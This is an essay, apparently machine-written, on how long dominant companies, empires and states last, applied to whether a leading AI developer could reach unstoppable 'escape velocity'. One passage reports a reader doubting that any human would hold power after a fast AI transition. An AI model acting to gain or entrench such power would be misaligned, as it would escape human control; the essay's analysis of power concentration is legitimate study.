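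Kwon and colleagues are similarly undecided about whether generative AI will make the economy more concentrated.

Even if AI turns out to resemble manufacturing, today's leading developers could still lose their lead. The precedent would be a group of companies, founded around the same time, that keep overtaking one another. To people outside those companies, this might feel much like a permanent concentration of power.

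### How far the record applies to AGI

Survivorship bias affects even the studies that try to avoid it. Very few companies in Daepp and colleagues' database die before 1975, probably because the early records left out many that failed. Their results changed little when they used only the later years. The giant companies Hannah studied had already survived a shake-out after the merger boom at the turn of the twentieth century, and Hannah expects a list from ten years earlier would show faster decline. AI developers may not have had their shake-out yet. If so, the hazard rate for today's leaders could be well above 2% for some years, even if the eventual winners last much longer.

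Governments also strongly influenced these outcomes. The United States has had antitrust law since 1890, and some dominant companies may have given up market share to avoid prosecution. The economist George Stigler argued that U.S. Steel's early decline was deliberate, because the company chose to take high profits while competitors grew. Hannah doubts that many of the giants planned their decline, since their histories mostly describe managers struggling with poor profits. Antitrust action did not always weaken companies. Several successors of Standard Oil, which the US government broke up in 1911, were among the best performers on the list, while U.S. Steel, which escaped a break-up, was among the worst.

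Nationalisation was a more direct threat. Governments at some point took over every Russian, French and Mexican company on the 1912 list, and many of the German ones. The hazard rates therefore describe companies that a government could overrule. A company that controlled its government would not face that part of the risk, but the studies can't be used to calculate how much lower its hazard rate would be.

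None of these companies had anything like AGI. They all needed thousands of workers, and their competitors could hire equally capable people. Even U.S. Steel made up only about 9% of the combined value of the hundred giants. A hazard rate of around 2% a year is a reasonable first guess for an AI developer whose rivals stay a few months behind. We have no comparable companies from which to estimate a rate for a developer far ahead of everyone else.

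## How long empires and states have lasted, and whether they are getting larger

Unlike the companies in those studies, empires had no government above them, so their record may be a better guide to a developer too powerful for any government to overrule. The record also covers five thousand years instead of one century, but historians often disagree about when an empire began or ended.

### Average lifetimes

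In *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), Samuel Arbesman found that 41 empires from between 3000 BC and AD 600 lasted 220 years on average. Their lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, which would be expected if an empire's risk of ending stayed the same as it aged. The data, reprinted in Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*, range from 30 years for the Yuen-Yuen, a nomadic empire in Central Asia, to a thousand years for Elam, in what is now Iran.

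Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the analysis with 168 empires, defined as political entities in which a ruling state governs at least one subordinate state. They lasted 298 years on average. Their median duration was 210 years, close to the 207 expected from an exponential distribution with that mean (ln 2 times the mean). A formal test also found no significant departure from the exponential curve, but it was less likely to detect one because Ciliberti had estimated the curve's mean from the same data.

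A mean of 298 years implies a hazard rate of 1/298, or about 0.34% a year. The share of empires that last a thousand years is then

e^(−1000/298) ≈ 0.035

or about 3.5%. That would be six of the 168, and at least five actually lasted that long: Elam, the Pandyan dynasty of southern India, the Roman and Byzantine Empires, and the Republic of Venice.

The largest industrial companies of 1912 each had about a 2% chance per year of dropping out of the world's top hundred, roughly six times these empires' yearly chance of ending. But for a power to have a 99% chance of lasting a millennium, its yearly chance of ending would have to be more than 300 times lower than that of these empires.

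In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) found instead that a premodern state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its formation and then levelled off. Luke Kemp, one of the researchers, writes in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that the team's dataset contained 324 states from between 2000 BC and AD 1800, and that a second database of 291 showed the same pattern. The pattern also held when the researchers excluded dynasties, which tend to be short-lived because families die out or fight over the succession.

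But states don't age the way people do. A person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, so very few people live past 100. A state's risk eventually stops rising, so a few states can last far longer than the rest.

### Constant and rising risks

If empires decay with age, old ones should be more likely to end than young ones. Scheffer and colleagues found that the risk did rise with age, but only for the first two centuries. Among listed companies, Daepp and colleagues found that old ones were no more likely to end than young ones.

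The two patterns can produce almost the same average lifetime. Suppose a state's annual risk of ending rises steadily from zero to 0.5% over its first 200 years and then stays there. These invented numbers give a mean lifetime close to Ciliberti's.

| | Constant risk of 0.34% a year | Risk rising to 0.5% over 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Mean lifetime | 298 years | 292 years |
| Ends within 50 years | 15% | 3% |
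| Lasts 1,000 years | 3.5% | 1.1% |

With the rising risk, a newly dominant power is safer in its first decades but less likely to last a millennium.

Individual empires could also weaken with age even if the rate of collapse across many empires is constant. Some empires may be fragile from the start. These tend to fall early, which lowers the average risk among the survivors. That could cancel out the growing risk from ageing and keep the overall rate constant. The levelling off after two centuries could have a similar cause.

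### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they define a lifetime differently. Arbesman's data came from the political scientist Rein Taagepera, who measured the areas of empires in historical atlases and counted only the years an empire spent above half its stable maximum size. By that measure Rome lasted 400 years and Byzantium 350, whereas in Ciliberti's data each lasted just over a thousand years.

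The samples differ too. Scheffer and colleagues used a dataset that Kemp built and describes in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024). It leaves out city-states and 30 other entities whose dates or statehood were too uncertain. Those 30 include Elam and the Venetian Empire, two of the longest-lived empires in Ciliberti's data.

To count as a state in Kemp's dataset, a government also had to be able to function without relying on its ruler's charisma. A conqueror's empire that fell apart at his death might therefore not qualify. Other short-lived states may be missing because they left few records. Such omissions would make young states look safer than they were, and could explain part of the rise in risk that Scheffer and colleagues found. But Arbesman could easily have missed a moderate rise, because he studied only 41 empires.

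Historians also disagree about dates. Kemp's example is the Byzantine Empire, which might have ended in 1453, when the Ottomans took Constantinople, in 1204, when crusaders sacked it, or in the seventh century, when the Islamic Caliphates conquered much of the empire's territory. Scheffer and colleagues dealt with this by using both early and late estimates. Errors can also come from how a long history is split into separate states. Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera’s Lists of Largest Empires* (2020) points out that people tend to treat Roman and Byzantine history as one state but each Chinese dynasty as a different one.

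The evidence for a rising risk is somewhat better because it comes from more states and two databases, but the missing short-lived states leave some doubt. If lock-in occurred, the risk would fall towards zero in old states, and none of the three studies found this.

### What ended when a state ended

The end of a state in these datasets can mean anything from a coup to the loss of an entire civilisation. Kemp's dataset records an ending when Rome changed from a republic to an empire, and when a warlord founded a new dynasty in China. The measured risk of ending therefore combines real collapses with changes of elite, which Kemp hopes to separate in future versions.

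In China, the system of government lasted much longer than any emperor or dynasty. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found in *Here today, gone tomorrow* that emperors' reigns ended at a constant rate from 221 BC to 1911, with a half-life of ten years. Dynasties lasted up to about 300 years, while rule by an emperor and a bureaucracy lasted, with interruptions, for more than 2,000. When the Qing dynasty replaced the Ming in 1644, it kept most of the old ministries and the examinations that selected officials. Although the wars of conquest killed millions of people, the survivors still paid taxes to much the same kind of government.

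The equivalent for an AI developer would be a boardroom coup or a change of owner that left its models, data centres and customers in place. People outside the company might notice little difference.

Some collapses were much more severe. Mycenaean Greece lost its government, its writing and much of its population. Kemp notes that many communities survived even collapses like this, and some prospered. By one estimate, wealth inequality in the late western Roman Empire was three quarters of the theoretical maximum, so many of its subjects had little to lose when it fell.

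An empire can also break up into pieces that are still enormous. The historical maps in *Cliopatria* (Bennett, Mutch and colleagues, 2025) show the Mongol Empire covering 24.8 million square kilometres in 1250. By 1300 it had split, but its three largest successors together covered 23.2 million, and one of them, Yuan China, was still the largest state in the world. The Russian Empire covered 23.0 million square kilometres in 1900 and the Soviet Union 22.4 million in 1950. Revolution and civil war had replaced Russia's rulers but left most of its territory under one government. The break-up of 1991 dispersed more power, though Russia kept about three quarters of the Soviet Union's land.

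Other states disappear because a neighbour annexes them. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (Bennett, 2022) describes a computer simulation of the Old World in which 30% of states collapsed from within and growing neighbours annexed the rest. An annexation counts as the end of a state but makes power more concentrated, as a merger does among companies. The largest simulated empires had few rivals strong enough to invade them, and all of these empires collapsed from within. However, Bennett built internal collapse into the model by assuming that the elite of any farming state eventually outgrows the positions available to it. The simulation therefore can't show that real empires had to end this way.

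### Whether empires shrink before they fall

Ciliberti also estimated each empire's size by counting the modern countries within its borders. On average, an empire grew for the first 80% of its life and then shrank somewhat, but when it ended it was still close to its average size over its lifetime. The shrinking came mainly from longer-lived empires. Those that lasted less than three centuries typically grew by about half and then kept that size until they ended.

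This suggests that a dominant power can fall without a long decline first. But we can't tell from an average curve how many of the 168 empires followed it. The Roman Empire shrank gradually, while the Holy Roman Empire stayed about the same size for most of its existence. Counting countries also misses any territory lost within a single modern country.

Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, argue instead that empires follow a smooth curve of rise, peak and decline. In their model an empire of size x grows at the rate

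dx/dt = r x (1 − e^(αt))

where t is the number of years since the empire's peak and is negative before it. The constant r measures the drive to expand. The exponential term is a growing burden of administration that cancels out this drive at the peak and then exceeds it. As evidence of such a burden, Roman and colleagues cite Britain's Colonial Service, which grew from about 1,000 overseas officers in 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954, long after the empire had stopped growing.

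The curve fits their 14 empires fairly well, but that is weak evidence about empires in general. Roman and colleagues left out the Roman, Ottoman and Byzantine Empires, among others, because their histories did not meet the model's conditions. They also smoothed out some sudden losses, arguing that declines look too abrupt in Taagepera's data because he recorded an empire's greatest extent just before a major contraction. One of these was Portugal's loss of 90% of its area between 1820 and 1822, but that loss really was sudden, since Brazil, which made up most of the area, declared independence in 1822. The model also assumes that every empire will decline, because the burden in its equation grows with time whatever the empire's size.

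### The growth of the largest states

Even if each empire eventually ends, later ones might be larger, until one of them controls everything. *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (Taagepera, 1997) found that the largest states had grown over five thousand years, with sudden increases around 3000 BC, 600 BC and AD 1600. *How Top States Have Become Larger* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) links these increases to how fast messages could travel.

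The table uses Bennett and colleagues' more recent measurements, which broadly agree with Taagepera's. The last column is the share of the world's land outside Antarctica.

| Year | Largest state | Area (million km²) | Share of land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 BC | New Kingdom of Egypt | 0.6 | 0.5% |
| 500 BC | Achaemenid (Persian) Empire | 5.6 | 4% |
| 1280 | Mongol Empire | 28.0 | 21% |
| 1500 | Mongol Khanate | 4.6 | 3% |
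| 1920 | British Empire | 36.8 | 28% |
| 1950 | Soviet Union | 22.4 | 17% |
| 2000 | Russia | 17.0 | 13% |

To measure concentration across all states, Taagepera used an "effective number" of states. If each state i has a share pᵢ of the world's land, the effective number is

N = 1 / Σpᵢ²

If four states hold 45%, 29%, 21% and 5% of the land, N is 3, so land is about as concentrated as if three equal states shared it. Taagepera estimated that N, measured by area, fell from nearly a million in 3000 BC to 24 in the 1990s. The starting figure is largely an assumption, because where historical maps showed no state, Taagepera treated the land as belonging to very small groups, possibly single families.

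If the trend continued, there would eventually be only one state. In *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) estimate that this would happen around the year 3700 if they extrapolate from area and around 5000 if they use population. They stress that these projections are not predictions, because a hundred years has often been enough to change the number and size of states completely.

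The past century is a good example. In 1920 the British and French empires and the Soviet republics covered about 28%, 10% and 16% of the world's land. Those three alone limit the effective number to at most

1 / (0.28² + 0.10² + 0.16²) ≈ 9

so the rise to 24 by the 1990s means that territory became much less concentrated.

The number of sovereign states has also risen. The United Nations had 51 members when it was founded in 1945 and has 193 now. Those figures exaggerate the increase, because some existing countries joined late, but another count also shows a large rise, from 74 independent countries in 1946 to 192 in 1995. Most of the new states were former colonies, and others came from the break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. States have grown larger over the long run, but that trend has had large reversals.

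Larger states have not lasted longer either. Taagepera found that large states typically spent 130 years above half their maximum size, and that this had not changed in five thousand years. Bennett and colleagues also found no connection between size and duration among nearly 700 states. Power could therefore become more concentrated over the long run without any particular holder becoming more secure, as with the largest American companies.

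States that grew quickly tended to shrink sooner. Taagepera compared the time a state spent above half its maximum size with the time it had taken to grow from 20% to 80% of that maximum. The median ratio was about three. If the same ratio applied to AI developers, one that became dominant in five years would stay dominant for about fifteen. But the historical ratios ranged from 0.5 to 15, which would give anywhere from two and a half to 75 years.

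### What determines the size of a country

In *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997), the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore explain the size of countries as a trade-off. Large countries can divide the cost of government among more taxpayers, but their citizens differ more in what they want and have to share one government.

To see how this works, suppose that a government costs $10 billion a year no matter how many people it serves, and that each additional million people makes its policies less suitable for the average citizen, by the equivalent of $100. In a country of s million people, the cost per person in dollars is

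10,000/s + 100s

The total cost per citizen is lowest when s is 10. In a country of 10 million people, each citizen pays $1,000 in tax and loses another $1,000 from policies that don't quite suit them. With only 1 million people, the tax alone would be $10,000 each, and with 100 million, the loss from unsuitable policies would be $10,000 each. In general, if F is the fixed cost of government and d is the cost of differences between citizens, the best size is √(F/d).

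Countries need not be the most efficient size. People who live far from the capital, or who want different things from those near it, pay the same taxes as everyone else for a government that suits them less. In Alesina and Spolaore's model, letting people vote on borders therefore produces more and smaller countries than would be efficient. Rulers who need the consent of only a few people prefer larger countries, because each government they pay for then brings in more revenue.

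Open trade makes it easier for a country to be small. If companies can sell only at home, those in a small country have a small market and lose the benefits of mass production. Singapore, with about six million people, avoids this by selling to the rest of the world. In later work with Romain Wacziarg, Alesina and Spolaore argued that open trade and the number of countries reinforce each other, since small countries have more to gain from keeping trade open.

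The decades after 1945 fit this account, because trade barriers fell while the number of countries rose. But trade may not have caused the increase, since many colonies had been trying to become independent for decades and the Second World War had left the European powers less able to stop them.

Most of the research on how AI affects coordination is about companies, but some of it may carry over to governments. Wei Dai suggested that some countries might put one AGI in charge of their whole economies. If larger economies gained more from this, size would become more valuable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to give company headquarters local knowledge. If it did the same for national governments, they could adapt their policies to each region, which would lower d and make larger countries work better.

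AI that did the work of civil servants cheaply would have the opposite effect. In the example above, cutting the fixed cost of government to a quarter would reduce the best size from 10 million people to 5 million. The model doesn't show which effect would be larger. It also assumes that people's objections to distant rule still influence borders, but a government with an AI-run army and police might be able to ignore those objections.

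## Overreach and the coalitions that form against a dominant power

A government that could ignore its own citizens' objections would still have to pay for everything it controlled, and other powers might still unite against it. The argument that concentrated AI power would break up depends on these two pressures.

A power overreaches when it loses more than it gains by expanding further. The political scientist Robert Gilpin applied this test to each new step of expansion, as Victoria Hui explains in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*. The losses tend to rise with distance, because a state's power weakens farther from home and conquered people often resist.

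Suppose every province pays an empire $10 billion a year. The nearest costs $1 billion a year to hold, the next $2 billion, and so on. The tenth province breaks even, and the eleventh loses $1 billion a year. Yet an empire of fifteen provinces still makes $30 billion a year overall, and it would not lose money overall until it added a twentieth. An empire can therefore overreach long before it is in serious trouble, and it may withdraw from the unprofitable provinces in time.

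Almost every large power that fell had been defending something expensive, so overreach is easy to blame after the event. A fair test must estimate what the latest expansions cost and earned without treating the fall as evidence. It must also count the powers that overreached and survived, and those that fell for other reasons, such as a coal company that shrank because its customers switched to oil.

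### Imperial overstretch

The historian Paul Kennedy gave the best-known account of overreach in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). He argues that a country takes on colonies, allies and borders to defend while its economy is growing faster than its rivals', and that these commitments remain after the rivals catch up. A Christian Science Monitor review of the book, *Lesson from five centuries of history*, describes such powers as trapped between growing commitments and dwindling income, with taxpayers unwilling to make up the difference. Kennedy called this "imperial overstretch".

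One of Kennedy's cases is the Habsburg family, which ruled Spain, Austria, the Low Countries and much of Italy, and fought for mastery of Europe from 1519 to 1659. According to Hui, the Habsburgs hired mercenaries, who mutinied when their wages were late, and borrowed from lenders who took over tax collection for years ahead. They also sold public offices to people who then kept part of the revenue. Both the Habsburgs and their main rival, France, were constantly close to bankruptcy, and Kennedy compared the two to "punch-drunk boxers".

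Hui blames these methods more than the size of the commitments. A state that could tax and conscript its people directly might have sustained the same wars. If so, whether a power is overstretched depends on how it raises money and soldiers as well as on the size of its commitments.

Kennedy warned that the United States ran the same risk because it had inherited commitments made decades earlier. His warning seemed plausible in 1987. According to *For over 30 years, Paul Kennedy's The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (Cox, 2023), the national debt had grown under Reagan from $997 billion to $2.85 trillion, and defence spending had risen by at least 30%. Serious analysts expected Japan's economy to overtake America's.

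Within five years, Soviet power in Europe had collapsed, Japan's boom had ended and the Soviet Union had broken up. The United States then had eight years of strong growth. It was already the strongest country, and its lead grew, as Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth note in *International Relations Theory and the Consequences of Unipolarity*.

The theory fitted the Soviet case better, since the Soviet Union spent a much larger share of a smaller economy on its military. Cox quotes a Norwegian historian who thought that Soviet events fitted the theory "almost perfectly". Kennedy had also never predicted an American collapse, and could later point to China's growth and the costly wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. But his warning is hard to prove wrong because he gave no date.

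An AI developer's equivalent of distant garrisons might be the long compute contracts it signed while its revenue was growing fast. Anthropic's lease on Colossus 1 carries less risk of overreach, because either side can end it at short notice.

### Falling returns to complexity

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, Tainter (1988) looks for the cause of collapse inside the society. Societies solve problems by becoming more complex, adding officials, soldiers, specialists and rules. They try the solutions that need the fewest resources first, so each further addition tends to need more and achieve less. Tainter cites a modern estimate that research spending has to grow by 4–5% a year to raise productivity by 2% a year. At 4.5%, spending would grow ninefold in fifty years and productivity only 2.7-fold.

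Falling returns use up a society's reserves, so that an invasion or a run of bad harvests it would once have survived can destroy it. Rising taxes also give regions less reason to stay loyal. Tainter defines collapse as a rapid loss of complexity, within a few decades at most.

The western Roman Empire is the most famous of Tainter's cases. Early conquests brought so much treasure that Romans paid little or nothing for the next ones. Once Rome had spent the plunder, it still had to govern and defend the provinces, and later additions such as Britain probably never paid for themselves. Emperors dealt with emergencies by putting less silver in coins and raising taxes, which doubled between 324 and 364. Farmers abandoned poorer land because it no longer yielded enough to cover the tax, and some people welcomed the invaders. North Africa became more prosperous under the Vandals, then declined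 when the eastern emperor Justinian reconquered it and brought back imperial taxes.

This mechanism is plausible but hard to test. Tainter acknowledges that no collapsed ancient society kept the records needed to measure its returns, and that societies can endure falling returns for centuries. Ross (1993) argues in *Look upon my works, ye mighty, and despair* that the western empire did not collapse in Tainter's sense at all. On this view, much of the image of sudden ruin comes from later writers who had reasons to exaggerate it, such as monks who claimed that their monasteries had been founded in a wilderness.

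Tainter also argued that a society can collapse into smaller units only if no strong neighbour is ready to take it over, and that today rivals would absorb a failing state or lenders would rescue it. If the same applies to AI companies, a leading developer that failed would probably lose its staff, models and data centres to competitors of similar size, and power would stay about as concentrated as before.

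### Balance-of-power theory

A dominant power may also fall because others unite against it. According to balance-of-power theory, no state comes to dominate a system of independent states, because the others see the danger and act to prevent it. They can build their own strength and copy the leader's methods, which political scientists call internal balancing. They can also form an alliance against the leader, known as a balancing coalition.

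The standard cases are European. By 1810 Napoleon controlled most of the continent, but Britain, Russia, Prussia and Austria together defeated him in 1814 and again in 1815. Nazi Germany also controlled most of the continent and lost to an alliance whose main members, the United States and the Soviet Union, became enemies soon afterwards.

Bitter rivals can cooperate against a dominant power, but they were late to do so against both Napoleon and Hitler. Austria and Prussia sent troops to help Napoleon invade Russia in 1812, and changed sides only after the invasion had failed. The Soviet Union signed a pact with Hitler in 1939 and fought him only when he attacked it two years later. Germany then declared war on the United States. The dominant power's aggression did much to create the coalition in each case, which supports the link between overreach and resistance and suggests that a more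 patient conqueror might have faced less opposition.

*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) cites the historian Ludwig Dehio's argument that powers from outside Europe's core, notably Russia and the United States, repeatedly restored the balance of power there. If a company or country dominated the whole world, no outside power would be left to do this.

*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) draws on eight case studies of state systems beyond modern Europe, including Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek city-states, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. Kaufman and colleagues, who edited the companion book, write that the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". Hegemony here means that one power dominates most of a region, so Rome counts even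 though it never conquered the Parthian Empire to its east. The cases therefore show that balancing against a dominant power can fail, but not that one power could dominate the world.

*The Balance of Power in the Balance* (Nexon, 2009), a review of four books on the subject, concluded that balance is not the natural state of international politics, though a weaker version of balance-of-power theory might survive. Events since the Cold War have not supported the stronger version. According to *Unrest Assured* (2011), Kenneth Waltz, its leading advocate, expected other great powers to challenge American dominance soon, while William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that it would last for decades. China has since become a serious rival, but mainly through its own growth rather than by leading an alliance of great powers.

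### How Qin conquered its rivals

For more than three centuries, ancient China behaved much as the theory predicts, as one state after another tried to dominate the rest and failed. From 356 BC, the relatively weak state of Qin began to conscript all its men, tax almost everything above subsistence and replace nobles with appointed officials. By 221 BC it had conquered all six of its main rivals.

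Hui counts 95 wars involving great powers in this period. Qin started 51 of them and won 47 of those. Its six rivals responded to these attacks with an alliance only eight times, and they kept attacking one another, in 27 of the 95 wars.

Qin exploited these divisions. In 312 BC it offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon his ally, Qi, but then handed over only six. In 247 BC an alliance led by a general from Wei defeated Qin. Qin then bribed Wei officials to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king of Wei dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved.

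For much of this time Qin's six rivals were unsure whom to unite against, because Qi was at least as strong as Qin until 288 BC. In 284 BC an alliance crushed Qi, which left Qin as the obvious threat, but by then several of its other rivals were badly weakened. By 257 BC Qin held about half the territory, and all six together were no longer a match for it.

Qin overreached after unifying China. The First Emperor's campaigns on several frontiers used more resources than they gained, and heavy taxes and forced labour provoked rebellions. The dynasty fell in 206 BC, fifteen years after its victory. But the Han dynasty then rebuilt the empire using Qin's administrative system. Overreach ended Qin's rule, but it only briefly broke up the power Qin had concentrated.

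### Why coalitions form too late

A successful coalition protects every threatened state, including those that did nothing to help. Each is therefore tempted to let the others fight, which economists call free-riding. Suppose that stopping the leader is worth 100 to each of its rivals, and that joining the coalition costs a rival 40. If p is the chance that its contribution decides the outcome, joining pays only when

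100p > 40, or p > 0.4

In a coalition of six, few members would expect to matter that much. If the leader offers a rival 30 to stay out, joining pays only when

100p > 40 + 30, or p > 0.7

The leader can therefore keep a rival out of a coalition by offering it much less than it would gain from stopping the leader, especially if the leader approaches rivals one at a time.

AI companies have similar reasons not to join forces against a leader. SpaceX, Amazon and Google all have AI models that compete with Anthropic's, but they also earn money by renting computing power to Anthropic. These are ordinary business deals rather than bribes, but a supplier still loses money if it helps to weaken a good customer. It is also difficult for a company that fears domination to judge whether Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or a Chinese developer is the most dangerous, and weakening one could help another.

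A government needs no allies to act against a company, as long as the government is still the stronger of the two.

### The "escape velocity" argument

*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, the August 2026 essay, builds its argument on these delays. Its premises are roughly:

1. AI that can replace most human labour would let its owner become far more powerful than any earlier company.
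2. AI that speeds up AI research would let the owner gain this power within a few years.
3. Rivals could stop the owner by combining, but they need time to recognise the threat, agree on a response and carry it out.
4. Past some threshold, the owner's power sustains its own growth and exceeds anything a coalition could use against it.

The owner becomes unstoppable if

time to reach the threshold < time to recognise + time to agree + time to act

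The first premise depends on the contested idea that AI removes the limits on company size. The essay cites early evidence for the second premise: Anthropic's annualized revenue grew fivefold in the first five months of 2026. The essay suggests that a company's revenue could grow from about $10 billion a year in 2025 to tens of trillions in less than four years.

But small changes in the growth rate make a large difference. At the pace of those five months, Anthropic's annualized revenue would grow from $65 billion in August to $10 trillion in another 15 months. At the slower pace of May to August, it would take almost four years, and rivals would have over two and a half more years to combine.

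History supports the third premise, but not the essay's emphasis on speed. The essay argues that conquerors such as Napoleon failed once they slowed down, but European states had been forming coalitions against France since the 1790s, well before his expansion slowed. They finally defeated him after he lost most of an army in Russia. Qin took 135 years to conquer its rivals. Hui argues that for decades Qin benefited from not seeming unusually threatening, whereas the innovations of revolutionary France alarmed everyone. A sudden rise leaves rivals less time to respond, but it may also make them recognise the danger sooner. A slow rise can end in domination if the leader keeps its rivals divided.

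The fourth premise is the hardest to assess, because nobody knows where the threshold is. The essay proposes tracking companies' revenue growth and countries' shares of compute, but doesn't say what level of either would be too high. It says a coalition could still outmatch Anthropic.

The essay treats Meta's price war and the largest AI companies' support for open-weight models as early balancing against Anthropic. Kaufman and colleagues count an action as balancing only if it aims to check a potential hegemon. By that standard the price war is weak evidence, because companies cut prices to win customers no matter who leads. Publicly supporting open-weight models requires little of a company, and one that sells chips or cloud services may gain from their spread. Critics of the idea of "soft balancing" against the United States similarly regard it as a new name for ordinary diplomatic friction.

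Cheap models and open weights limit what a leading developer can charge, whether or not their makers meant to stop it from becoming dominant. But they would do much less against a developer that kept its best model for its own research and gained its advantage that way.

The essay applies the same reasoning to countries. A fast transition would leave the United States dominant, while one lasting decades would give China and middle-sized countries time to work together. A reader objected to this switch from companies to countries, doubting that any human would hold the power after a fast transition and expecting that, if one did, it would be the developer and not its home government. The author replied that the framework covers both and that "government" mainly means the executive branch and national-security agencies, but agreed that a faster transition makes a company more likely to win.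 The essay's main evidence is that Anthropic has held its own in disputes with the US government, which shows bargaining power but falls well short of showing that a company could overrule a state.

### The view that every giant falls

In *The empire always falls*, Joan Westenberg (2026) makes a more popular argument, relying on the historical pattern without asking whether AI changes its causes. Westenberg expects today's AI companies to fall as Rome, the British Empire, Nokia and Research In Motion (RIM), the maker of the BlackBerry, did. In this account, success stops people inside a dominant organisation from seeing its weaknesses. Its leaders then make a serious mistake, and a newcomer with a different approach exploits it. At Nokia, middle managers were so afraid of their superiors that they stopped passing on bad news about competitors. Westenberg also cites Clayton Christensen's *The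 Innovator's Dilemma*, which argues that established companies fail to respond to new technologies because doing so would damage their existing business.

The record of large companies and empires suggests that most leaders eventually lose their position. The claim about blindness also has some support, since Google invented the transformer and still let OpenAI overtake it. But Westenberg goes too far in saying that the pattern has held for "every empire and every corporation in human history". Procter & Gamble, already a giant in 1912, was far larger by 1995. The essay rightly warns against assuming that current trends will continue, but it makes much the same assumption about the decline of past giants.

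The examples also don't show that power disperses when a dominant company or empire falls. The British Empire divided into many independent countries, but Nokia and RIM lost their market to Apple and Google, whose software now runs nearly all smartphones. Westenberg mainly argues against the prediction that AI will leave most people permanently without work. The fall of today's AI companies would not refute that prediction, because AI could keep replacing workers under new owners, just as people kept buying smartphones after Nokia's decline.

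## What happened to the East India Company, Standard Oil and AT&T

Nokia lost its market because its customers could buy another phone. The people the East India Company taxed had no alternative, and in 1980 most Americans could get a telephone line only from AT&T. Governments ended the dominance of the East India Company, Standard Oil and AT&T. These three cases are a good test of whether growth leads to overreach, then resistance, then fragmentation, because historians know a lot about each step.

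### The East India Company

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company at the end of 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. The charter was vague enough for later directors to "claim jurisdiction over all English subjects in Asia", the historian William Dalrymple writes in *The Anarchy* (2019). For about 150 years the company mainly traded from fortified ports. The historian Philip Stern argues in *The Company-State* that it already acted as a government in those ports, with its own courts, taxes and soldiers.

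The East India Company began to conquer large territories in Bengal. In 1757 Bengali bankers paid it more than £4 million to overthrow the province's ruler, according to a Lowy Institute review of Dalrymple's book. In 1765, after another victory, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. The company could now pay for an army out of taxes and use the army to win more territory to tax. This was close to the self-sustaining growth of power that the "escape velocity" essay describes.

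Within seven years the company was nearly bankrupt. Its military costs had risen, its shareholders had voted themselves a dividend of 12.5%, and it had promised the British government £400,000 a year. It also raised taxes during the Bengal famine of 1769–70, which killed at least a million people and perhaps as many as 10 million, as Gautam Mukunda writes in The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too*. In June 1772 a London bank failed and credit became scarce. The company couldn't sell the tea filling its warehouses or pay its debts, so it asked the government for help.

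Parliament lent the East India Company £1.4 million in 1773. A separate law, the Tea Act, helped the company sell its surplus tea in America, where colonists in Boston threw some of the tea into the harbour. In return for the rescue, Parliament began to take control of the company, and later Acts extended that control.

| Year | What the state took | What the company kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | A say in who governed Bengal, and access to the company's letters from India | Its trade, territory and army |
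| 1784 | Control of civil, military and tax policy, through a Board of Control | Its trade and most appointments |
| 1813 | The monopoly of trade with India | The monopoly of tea and of trade with China |
| 1833 | All its remaining trade | The administration of India on the Crown's behalf |
| 1858 | Its territory, army and administration | A dividend paid out of Indian taxes |
| 1874 | Its legal existence | Nothing |

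The transfer of power took 85 years, from the first Act to 1858. One reason was the company's influence in Parliament. According to Dalrymple, quoted in Common Dreams, about 40% of members of Parliament owned its shares and around one in 20 sat on its board. Mukunda gives a lower figure for the 1770s, when just under a quarter of members either owned shares in the company or received money from it. Talking Points Memo reports that men who had made fortunes in India also bought seats in Parliament.

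Distance was another reason. A letter from London could take six months to reach Calcutta, so officials in India often explained their decisions only after acting on them. The 1784 Act declared that conquest was against the nation's wishes, yet the company conquered much of India in the following decades. In 1788 the House of Lords began to try Warren Hastings, the former governor-general, for misconduct, and it acquitted him seven years later.

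Parliament had leverage over the East India Company because the company's charter had to be renewed about every twenty years. In 1813 and 1833, Parliament renewed it only on worse terms for the company.

Indian states had less success. In 1780 an army from Mysore destroyed a company force. The Lowy Institute review argues that the company would have lost completely if Mysore's alliance with Hyderabad and the Marathas had held together. Instead, the company made separate deals with Mysore's allies, much as Qin had done with its rivals.

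In 1857 Indian soldiers in the company's Bengal army rebelled, and the revolt spread across northern India. The company's recent annexations were among the many causes, so the revolt is a reasonable example of overreach. Dalrymple writes that ministers feared the company's greed would cost Britain its most valuable colony. British forces put down the rebellion, and Parliament transferred the company's powers to the Crown.

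The company's power passed to the British Crown rather than dispersing. Lord Canning, the company's last governor-general, stayed on as the Crown's first viceroy, and the new government collected the same taxes with many of the same officials. Britain ruled India for another 89 years, until it lost power in 1947 and British India was divided into India and Pakistan.

The shareholders did well out of the transfer. The 1833 Act had guaranteed them 10.5% a year from Indian taxes, and in 1874 the government bought out their stock at £200 for every £100 of face value.

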